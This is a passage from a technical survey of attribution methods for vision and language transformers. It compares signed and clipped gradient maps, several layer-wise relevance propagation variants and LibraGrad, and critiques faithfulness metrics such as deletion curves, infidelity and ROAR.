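Su and Luo compared BiCAM with rollout, Transformer Attribution and AG-CAM, which also combines attention with class gradients. The faithfulness tests on VOC and COCO used images with two classes.

| Measure | Dataset | Rollout | Transformer Attribution | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | ImageNet | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.521 | 0.542 |
| | VOC | 0.069 | 0.168 | 0.356 | 0.370 |
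| | COCO | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.281 | 0.297 |
| Faithfulness | ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| | VOC | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| | COCO | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

BiCAM ranks first in every row, though its lead over AG-CAM is small. Its IoU on VOC and COCO is calculated from the positive scores only. Su and Luo also compared the negative scores with the outlines of the other objects in the picture and found an IoU of 0.259 on VOC and 0.114 on COCO. Some of the negative evidence therefore falls on competing objects, but the overlap is low, especially on COCO.

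BiCAM's ImageNet masks also cover too much. They include 93% of the object's area, compared with 63% for AG-CAM, but only 59% of the mask lies on the object, compared with 83% for AG-CAM. This may be because Su and Luo rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. If the largest positive and negative scores are equal in size, a patch with a score of zero lands exactly on the threshold, so neutral background can easily end up in the mask.

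These results don't show that keeping the signs made BiCAM more faithful, because Su and Luo did not test a clipped version. They also left out GA and BT. On VOC, most of the gain over AG-CAM came from removing the most relevant patches first, where the area fell from 0.501 to 0.469. Patches with negative scores go last in that order, so their exact scores matter little. The ImageNet results are more consistent with a benefit from keeping the signs, because BiCAM's whole advantage there came from removing the least relevant patches first, which starts with the negative ones.

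### The Positive-to-Negative Ratio

Su and Luo also use the signed map to look for adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. They expect such changes to disturb the balance between supportive and suppressive evidence, which they measure with the Positive-to-Negative Ratio:

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \frac{\sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(-\phi_i, 0) + \epsilon}$$

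The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With scores of 0.26 and −0.23, the ratio is about 1.1. This measure requires signed scores, because a clipped map has no negative scores to put in the denominator.

Three standard attacks raised the ratio by an average of 0.46 to 0.79 on VOC images with at least two classes. Su and Luo report an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 for detecting the attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

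However, their detection signal is the ratio for the attacked image minus the ratio for the clean original, and anyone who has the original can compare the two images directly. A practical detector would have to use the ratio from a single image, which varies with the image's contents. Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against attackers who know about it. Comparing it with the classifier's confidence would also be useful, since an attack that raises the explained logit may raise the ratio too.

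### Positive, complete and absolute gradients

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compares signed and clipped scores more directly. It keeps GA's way of combining blocks and changes only the gradient that multiplies the attention map. GA uses the positive part of the gradient, the "complete" version uses the whole signed gradient, and the "absolute" version uses the gradient's absolute value.

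Cui and colleagues find that their absolute maps highlight the same regions whichever class the maps explain, and infer that the maps remove the classifier's influence and show what the encoder attends to. This inference is too strong, because the gradient still comes from one class's logit, and taking its absolute value removes only the sign of the effect.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found evidence that the direction matters. They removed the part of the input with the largest score, ignoring sign, and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the sign predicted. The table gives the share of inputs where it moved the wrong way.

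| Score | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention times signed gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A method that gives only positive scores can still do well on this test, because the test checks only the top-scoring part. GA clips negative values, yet it did better than the other methods that Liu and colleagues tried on transformers.

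In pictures with two animals, Cui and colleagues' complete gradients give positive scores to the animal being explained and negative scores to the other. GA often gives the second animal a small positive score. In pictures of a single animal, the maps from complete gradients are poor and sometimes highlight the background.

Cui and colleagues explain this failure by considering where attention would move if the logit fell. In an image with two animals, it would move from one to the other, but when there is only one animal, they argue, the other 999 classes all rely on the same region and their combined pull on attention has no meaningful direction.

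This explanation doesn't fit their set-up. The target's logit depends only on the final [CLS] vector and the output weights for that class, so the other 999 classes don't affect its gradient. They would if the method explained the probability instead. The failure might come from multiplying negative entries across blocks, or from many small negative entries outweighing the positive ones, as in BERT. A second animal in the image would provide negative evidence strong enough to stand out from this noise.

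One of the two ways Cui and colleagues offer to supply a contrast is to stitch a picture of another animal, such as a zebra, onto the photograph. The maps then cover the original animal well, but they explain the model's response to the stitched image rather than to the original photograph.

The other way keeps the same photograph and explains the difference between two logits, for example "snail" minus "conch". With signed scores, each block's contrast map is one class's weighted map minus the other's, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Evidence shared by both classes therefore cancels. Clipping breaks this relation. Cui and colleagues also divide the difference by the first logit, which changes how much each class's gradient counts. With logits of 10 and 5, the first class's gradient counts half as much as the second's.

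For a photograph of a bald eagle that ImageNet labels "kite", one of their contrast maps showed the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". They then looked through the training images for that class and found many bald eagles.

Otherwise, most of their evidence consists of selected pictures, which show the failure on single animals, the repair with a zebra and the behaviour of absolute gradients. Their one measured comparison with GA used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each stitched to a zebra. When they removed the most relevant patches first, complete gradients and GA performed about equally. When they removed the least relevant first, complete gradients did clearly better, and accuracy rose at the start as the zebra disappeared. This confirms that the negative scores found the zebra, but a test that adds a competing object to every picture strongly favours a signed method.

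### When signs help and when they add noise

In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) tested their signed method, CDAM, on unaltered photographs. CDAM applies gradient times input to the tokens that enter the last attention layer. Smooth CDAM averages 50 such maps with noise added to the tokens. They compared both with GA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and on 1,000 random ones.

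Fidelity in the table is the area between two logit curves, one from removing the least relevant pixels first and the other from removing the most relevant pixels first. Class separation is how much fidelity drops when the scores explain a different object in the same picture. Higher is better for both.

| Measure | Photographs | CDAM | Smooth CDAM | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | several objects | 632 | 827 | 643 |
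| Fidelity | random | 623 | 890 | 957 |
| Class separation | several objects | 739 | 823 | 293 |

The signed maps separate classes much better, but GA has the highest fidelity on random photographs. Grad-CAM reached 681 even though it normally keeps only positive values, so signs aren't the only way to separate classes. CDAM also differs from GA in using only the last block, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the signs.

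Tests that change only the clipping mostly favour it. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) explains vision transformers by averaging attention gradients over heads, tokens and blocks. With ViT-L on ImageNet, clipping the gradients before averaging them raised the area from 52.01 to 54.48 when the least relevant regions were removed first (higher is better), and lowered it from 16.80 to 15.23 when the most relevant were removed first (lower is better). With the larger ViT-H, the first measure rose from 60.28 to 61.72 and the second did not change.

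Clipping also helped in *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that write text about images. On the model LLaVA, clipping raised the IoU with object outlines from 31.56 to 36.34, although IoU measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Signed scores are therefore most useful when the input contains evidence for a competing class, or when the user wants to know why the model chose one class over another. Clipping is safer for ranking the evidence for a single object, especially in methods that sum gradients across many heads and tokens.

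## Passing relevance backward through every layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also produces signed scores, and its rules aim to conserve their total. Chefer and colleagues dropped the relevance pass when they simplified Transformer Attribution into GA. Other researchers kept that pass and extended it until LRP could propagate the output score backward through a whole transformer without using attention maps as the explanation.

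*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes an early use of LRP on a transformer, which measured how much each attention head mattered. The backward pass stopped at the layer that contained the heads, so the words received no scores. Carrying relevance back to the words requires rules for attention and layer normalisation, which classic LRP lacks.

### Where the total changes

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, began with gradient times input, which they rewrote as a form of LRP. If the relevance of a unit is its activity times its gradient, then for a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$ the chain rule gives

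$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Comparing the total relevance of a layer's inputs with that of its outputs shows whether that type of layer conserves relevance. A linear layer without bias terms does, but layer normalisation and attention do not.

For layer normalisation, Ali and colleagues' result simplifies to

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

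where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives. The individual scores need not be small, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely.

In attention, a token affects the output both through its content and through the attention weight it receives, and gradient times input counts both effects in full. Suppose that in one head, [CLS] has a query of 1 and attends to two tokens. Each token is a single number, 1 for the first and −1 for the second, which serves as both its key and its value. The match scores are then 1 and −1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76.

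Gradient times input gives the first token 1.09, the second 0.09 and the query 0.42. These scores add up to 1.60, more than twice the output. The second token gets a positive score because making its value more negative would draw attention away from it, which would raise the output slightly.

Ali and colleagues showed that the surplus depends on the covariance, under the attention weights, between the match scores and the token vectors. In the example this covariance is 0.42, and the surplus is twice that. The model computes the match scores from the token vectors, so the two will usually covary, and some heads will get too much or too little of the total.

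### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, so LRP's basic rule applies, with the attention weights in place of the learned weights. They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. In code, this takes one gradient-blocking instruction at each of these two places, followed by ordinary gradient times input. The repaired method is therefore at least as fast as the original. Later papers call it CP-LRP.

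In the example, CP-LRP assigns 0.88 to the first token, −0.12 to the second and 0 to the query, for a total of 0.76. Like GlobEnc, ALTI-Logit and DecompX, it holds the attention weights fixed, so it shares their weakness of giving a word no credit for redirecting attention to other words.

To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started with a text made up entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the original words from most to least relevant. With a good ranking, the probability of the correct class rises quickly. The table gives the area under the curve of that probability as words are restored, where higher is better, for two sets of film reviews and two of tweets.

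| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion in tweets | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.659 |
| GA | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| CP-LRP, attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| CP-LRP, normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
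| CP-LRP, both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

CP-LRP with both rules did best on all nine datasets, which included molecules and handwritten digits. It also did best on all nine when the least relevant parts were removed first. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule, and the attention rule alone made the result on IMDB slightly worse.

Before any repair, gradient times input beat GA on six of the nine datasets, even though its scores do not add up to the output. On the digit classifier, the total of its scores was almost anticorrelated with the output. An explainer can evidently rank words well even when its scores add up to the wrong total. The comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

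*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. The usual LRP rule passes relevance through an activation function $g$ unchanged. In terms of gradients, this means replacing the slope $g'(z)$ with $g(z)/z$, the slope of the same line through the origin that DecompX uses.

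### AttnLRP: splitting relevance across a product

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to the attention weights that CP-LRP ignores. Their rule for a product gives each factor half of the relevance. For the product of attention and values, $O = AV$, the attention weight $A_{ji}$ and the value $V_{ip}$ receive

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

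The attention weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function around the actual match scores $Z$, which gives

$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Bigl(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R(A_{ji'})\Bigr)$$

The subtraction accounts for how raising one weight lowers the others. Finally, the match score is a product of a query and a key, so each gets half of the score's relevance.

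In the two-token example, the output's relevance is 0.762. The first token's product, 0.881, is split equally between its weight and its value, with 0.440 going to each. The second token's product, −0.119, is split the same way, with −0.060 going to each. The softmax rule then assigns a relevance of 0.105 to each match score, and this is divided between the query and the two keys. The table compares the final scores.

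| | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.091 | 0.881 | 0.493 |
| Second token | 0.091 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Query | 0.420 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Total (output: 0.762) | 1.602 | 0.762 | 0.591 |

AttnLRP's relevance scores sum to less than the output being explained because its linear approximation of the softmax includes a constant term, and that term's share of the relevance isn't assigned to any token. AttnLRP therefore gives up some conservation in exchange for information about the attention weights.

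*AttnLRP* reports that its method is more faithful than alternatives on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5. The method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, and it also scores units inside the network. LRP's practical drawback has been that each architecture needs its own implementation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by applying LRP to the basic operations that a deep learning library records during the forward pass, such as additions and multiplications.

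### Two ways to write the same function

With more than two factors, the equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the intermediate result gets 12, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

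AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had already shown that classic LRP violates it. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and with a baseline of zero would give each of the three factors 8. Leave-one-out, which occludes one part at a time, also satisfies it, but would give each factor 24 because setting any of them to zero removes the whole 24.

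You and colleagues then built two small digit classifiers with the same weights. One computed $(QK^T)V$ and the other $Q(K^TV)$, which are equal because the models had no softmax. AttnLRP's scores for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave both models identical scores. But neither method agreed with leave-one-out. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for AttnLRP on one model and −0.07 on the other, and −0.37 for Integrated Gradients on both.

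This is a real flaw in the rule, but its practical importance is unclear. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two products, which prevents this reordering. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate the requirement.

Their second objection applies to ordinary transformers and concerns the softmax rule. If all the match scores are equal, attention is spread evenly by default, so the weights carry little information about the input, but LRP may still assign relevance to them. If the match scores are large but similar, the local approximation does not capture how much attention would shift if a token were removed.

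CP-LRP skips the softmax, so comparing it with AttnLRP is a way to test this. You et al. ran both on BERT, measured their correlation with leave-one-out scores, and ran deletion tests. The deletion gap in the table is the result for removing the least relevant parts first minus the result for removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
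|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short SST reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the two methods correlate with leave-one-out almost equally, and CP-LRP has the larger gap. You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference, yet its own deletion gap on IMDB is about half that of either LRP method. One reason may be that long reviews are repetitive, and leave-one-out understates the importance of redundant words. Their deletion test on IMDB also removed 16 tokens at a time, while leave-one-out removed one. A higher correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

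They also skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, skipping it in the last six raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from skipping it in all 12. Skipping it in the first three raised the correlation only to 0.23. The deletion gap was less regular. It was 0.98 when they skipped the softmax in every layer except the first, but 0.79 when they skipped it in all 12.

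You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as one unit, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters, but they do not offer a replacement rule.

### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP assign no relevance to a token's position. In models that add a position embedding $P_i$ to the word or patch embedding $E_i$, this loses part of the total. Their method, PA-LRP, divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ in proportion to the two parts, coordinate by coordinate:

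$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i}\,R(z_i)$$

If the embedding contributes 3 to a coordinate, the position contributes 1 and the relevance is 4, then the position receives 1.

LLaMA and many other language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. PA-LRP treats the rotation as one factor in a product and gives it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. For each token, it then adds up the positive relevance of the content and of the position in every layer, and discards the negative relevance.

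The table shows results for LLaMA-2 7B on IMDB. Activation is the area under the curve for the model's output, where higher is better. Error is the area under the squared difference from the original output, where lower is better.

| Method | Adding tokens: activation | Adding tokens: error | Removing tokens: activation | Removing tokens: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
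| Position scores alone | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

Bakish and colleagues take the position scores' strong performance as evidence that positions carry a distinct and important signal. But with rotary encodings, a position's relevance in each layer is half that of the rotated query and key, which also contain the token's content. So a word that matters for its meaning will also get a high position score.

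The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement also depends on clipping, which prevents positive and negative relevance from different layers from cancelling. Without it, PA-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. But with clipping, the final scores no longer add up to the output, even though the method was partly meant to restore conservation.

Bakish and colleagues report that on the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, PA-LRP's position scores alone reduced the error when adding tokens by 51%, while the full method reduced it by 39%. With LLaMA-3 8B, which they did not fine-tune, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on predicting the next word.

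The results on images are more mixed. On three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, PA-LRP improved scores by 2.8 to 6.3 points when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it improved the score for the predicted class on the two larger models but worsened it from 2.8 to 3.6 on the smallest.

### LibraGrad: repairing the gradient itself

Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, argue that gradient methods do badly on transformers because the backward pass is unbalanced. Their starting point is FullGrad, an explainer from 2019 that adds the contributions of the network's bias terms $b$ to gradient times input. A function is "FullGrad-complete" if these add up to its output:

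$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot x + \sum_b \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}\cdot b$$

Convolutional networks with ReLU units satisfy completeness almost everywhere, because near each input they are linear apart from a constant. Mehri and colleagues prove that multiplying two complete functions doubles the total attribution and dividing one by the other reduces it to zero. Transformers use both operations, since attention involves multiplication and layer normalisation involves division.

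LibraGrad leaves the model's output unchanged and corrects the backward pass in four places. It treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants, as CP-LRP does. An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1, and LibraGrad treats that gate as constant too. In models that multiply two branches of the feed-forward layer together, it halves the gradient of each branch. This is AttnLRP's equal split, so the same objection about the order of multiplication applies.

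Any explainer that uses gradients can run on the corrected backward pass. Mehri and colleagues tested eight such methods on seven vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They covered the patches of each photograph in order, from most to least relevant. The table gives the average result, scaled so that higher is better. A plus sign marks a version that combines maps from several layers. AttCAT is another method that combines attention with gradients, and HiResCAM and XGradCAM+ are variants of Grad-CAM.

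| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 |
| XGradCAM+ | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 |
| GA | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| TokenTM | 49.8 | 51.7 |

A random order scored 25.4, Integrated Gradients 32.1, CP-LRP 39.8, DecompX 42.0 and AttnLRP 44.9. The averages for GA and TokenTM exclude one model with no [CLS] token. On the other six models, FullGrad+ with LibraGrad averages 62.6, still well ahead of both.

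With ordinary gradients, GA and TokenTM lead the table. After the correction, two general-purpose methods, FullGrad+ and XGradCAM+, overtake them by a wide margin on average. A third, HiResCAM, overtakes only the uncorrected versions of GA and TokenTM. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialised explainers once the gradients are balanced. This is strong evidence that an older explainer can be repaired rather than replaced, but the repair is specific to the architecture, since someone has to know which operations to hold constant.

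Balanced gradients explain only part of FullGrad+'s success. Corrected gradient times input, at 45.1, still trails ordinary GA. FullGrad+ adds up such maps from every layer, which accounts for most of its remaining lead. Adding them also breaks completeness, because each layer's map already sums to the output, apart from the bias terms, so the total counts the output many times.

Completeness was a poor guide to performance on the deletion test. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between each method's total attribution and the model's output on 100 photographs. The average gap was 0.0 for corrected FullGrad, 6.2 for Integrated Gradients, 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for CP-LRP. Yet CP-LRP beat Integrated Gradients on the deletion test. Integrated Gradients has no gap in theory, and the researchers attribute its measured gap to numerical instability from approximating the integral with a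 sum of 50 steps.

Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement from LibraGrad as universal, which is slightly too strong. On a set of medical X-rays, LibraGrad lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6. When they measured how well heat maps matched object outlines, LibraGrad raised the average score of FullGrad+ from 43.4 to 67.9 and that of GA from 56.4 to 64.0, but it lowered the score of Grad-CAM+ on two of the seven models.

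They also tried FullGrad+ on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed cleanly, which avoids some of the trouble with covering patches of a photograph. LibraGrad raised FullGrad+'s score on the deletion check from 56.8 to 90.2, but they did not report GA's score for comparison.

To find out which corrections mattered, Mehri and colleagues removed them one at a time from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, one of the seven models. The deletion score fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the normalisation rule, to 65.2 without the attention rule and to 67.0 without the halving of branches. Removing the rule for activation functions hardly changed it. Removing both the normalisation and attention rules gave 61.2, a better score than removing only the normalisation rule, so adding one correction can lower the score when another is missing.

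Ali and colleagues had also found that normalisation mattered most. LibraGrad even helped on MLP-Mixer, an image model with layer normalisation but no attention. This suggests that much of the trouble with gradients in transformers has little to do with attention.

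## How faithfulness is measured

The correct attribution scores are unknown, so each test of faithfulness uses a substitute for them. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for attribution methods, groups the tests by what they compare a heat map with. Some use only the model's outputs on altered inputs. Others use the average of several models' heat maps, or a cue that the researchers planted in the images.

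### Deletion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the deletion test into a score. They replaced small squares of a photograph with random pixels, starting with the square that the heat map ranked highest, and averaged the drop in the class's output. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ of $L$ removals, the most-relevant-first score is

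$$\mathrm{MoRF} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}})\bigr)$$

A high MoRF means that the output falls early. The least-relevant-first score has the same form but starts from the bottom of the ranking:

$$\mathrm{LeRF} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}})\bigr)$$

A low LeRF means that the output survives the loss of the parts that the method ranks as irrelevant. The area between the two curves is

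$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}})\bigr) = \mathrm{MoRF} - \mathrm{LeRF}$$

and a high value is good. MoRF and LeRF average the drop in output, so high and low have the opposite meaning from the earlier tables for GA, which gave the area under the accuracy curve.

MoRF and ABPC can disagree about which of two methods is better. Suppose a classifier gives "not at all funny" a 0.9 probability of being a negative review. Without "not", the word "funny" lowers the probability to 0.3. Without "funny", the classifier has no evidence either way and returns 0.5. The words "at" and "all" have no effect. Method P ranks the words "not", "funny", "all", "at", and method Q ranks them "not", "all", "at", "funny".

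| Words removed | P, most relevant first | P, least relevant first | Q, most relevant first | Q, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average drop | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Q has the higher MoRF (0.44 against 0.36) because it leaves "funny" in place, which lowers the output. But P has the higher ABPC (0.20 against 0.12) because it keeps both important words until the end when the least relevant words are removed first. P seems the better explanation, since the prediction depends on both words.

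The disagreement depends on the interaction between "not" and "funny". If each word added a fixed amount to the output, and the test removed every word, ABPC would equal twice MoRF minus a constant, so the two scores would always rank methods the same way.

### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order, by asking whether they predict how far the output moves. In Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the definition is

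$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{T}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ the list of scores. Low is good.

The result depends on which changes the tester draws. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the earlier example, occlusion gives the scores (1, 1) and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (½, ½). If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the output falls by 1 each time. Occlusion predicts this exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while Integrated Gradients predicts a fall of ½ and has an infidelity of ¼. If the test sets both features to zero together, the output also falls by 1. Integrated Gradients now has an infidelity of 0, while occlusion has an infidelity of 1 because it predicts a fall of 2.

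Yeh and colleagues proved that the explainer with the best possible infidelity score depends on how the tester changes the input. It is occlusion when the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient when the changes are very small, and the Shapley value when the tester draws sets of features from a particular distribution. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester has a reason for choosing those changes.

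### Consensus and planted cues

PScore compares a method's map for one model with the average of the same method's maps for a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models:

$$\mathrm{PScore} = \cos\Bigl(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{M}} A(x,g),\ A(x,f)\Bigr)$$

$A(x,g)$ is the method's map for model $g$, and the cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. M4 uses nine models for images and six for text.

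The idea comes from *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), which used it to score models. The paper assumed that LIME and SmoothGrad were trustworthy and measured how close each of more than 80 classifiers came to the consensus. M4 does the reverse and uses the models to judge the explainer.

But maps can agree because they share an error. An explainer that ignored the model and always highlighted the middle of the picture would have a perfect PScore. M4 requires many well-trained models, and averaging over them reduces random errors but not shared ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues also found that classifiers with the same correct answer may rely on different features. Faithful maps should then differ, which would lower their PScore. On photographs of birds, the consensus of the models' maps matched the bird's outline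 better than any single model's map did, so a high PScore may partly reflect plausibility.

SynScore uses a planted answer. The researchers paint patches onto some photographs, change those photographs' labels, and train a classifier on the result. By design, only the patch can lead the classifier to the changed label, so a faithful map should highlight it:

$$\mathrm{SynScore} = \mathrm{metric}\bigl(\mathrm{Syn}(x),\ A(x,f)\bigr)$$

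$\mathrm{Syn}(x)$ marks the patch. The metric is average precision or AUROC, both of which are high when the patch's pixels have the highest attribution scores.

A painted patch is a single compact cue, so it may be much easier to find than the mixture of fur, ears and background behind an ordinary prediction. On ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all had a SynScore of at least 0.998, against 0.078 for random pixel scores. The test distinguished the three methods from random scores but not from one another. It also requires training a new model, which may behave differently from the one the user wants to explain.

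### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacing squares of a photograph with noise has the same problem as using BERT's mask token, since the output may fall just because the picture is strange. Samek and colleagues chose random pixels because they assumed that a region matters if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the output, but this does not remove the problem.

Random rankings show how large the effect can be. On ResNet-50, M4 reports a MoRF of 0.596 for a random order of patches, close to Grad-CAM's 0.628 and not far below Integrated Gradients' 0.709, so most of the drop evidently has little to do with the explanation. ABPC subtracts the damage that any order would do. On this metric, the random order scores only 0.007, while Grad-CAM scores 0.424 and Integrated Gradients 0.377. The ranking of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also reverses, as it did for P and Q.

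Another answer is to retrain the model, as in *Remove and retrain* (ROAR), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains new models on what is left, five for each attribution method and level of deletion. Because the new models are trained on masked images, a fall in their accuracy means the deleted pixels carried information. The test requires training so many models that *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it only on CIFAR10, a set of tiny images. When Integrated Gradients chose the pixels, accuracy held up until 70% of them were gone.

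That is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it appears. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reflect the key features of the dataset more than those of one particular model. For example, if we deleted the snow from the images and retrained the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, the new classifier could learn the animals' faces and keep its accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that had described the original classifier correctly. Redundant features cause the same problem, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

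*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a different problem, a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR. The CIFAR10 experiment fits this, since smoothing one method's maps brought it level with two that had been slightly ahead.

Transformers offer an easier remedy. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a tester has to fill the deleted region with something. A ViT works on a set of patches that carry their own positions, so *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes dropping the tokens for the deleted region and leaving the rest in place. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ViTs with dropped tokens still classified the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 assigned the masked versions to plausible but wrong classes. Masked inputs cause the same problem for LIME on convolutional networks.

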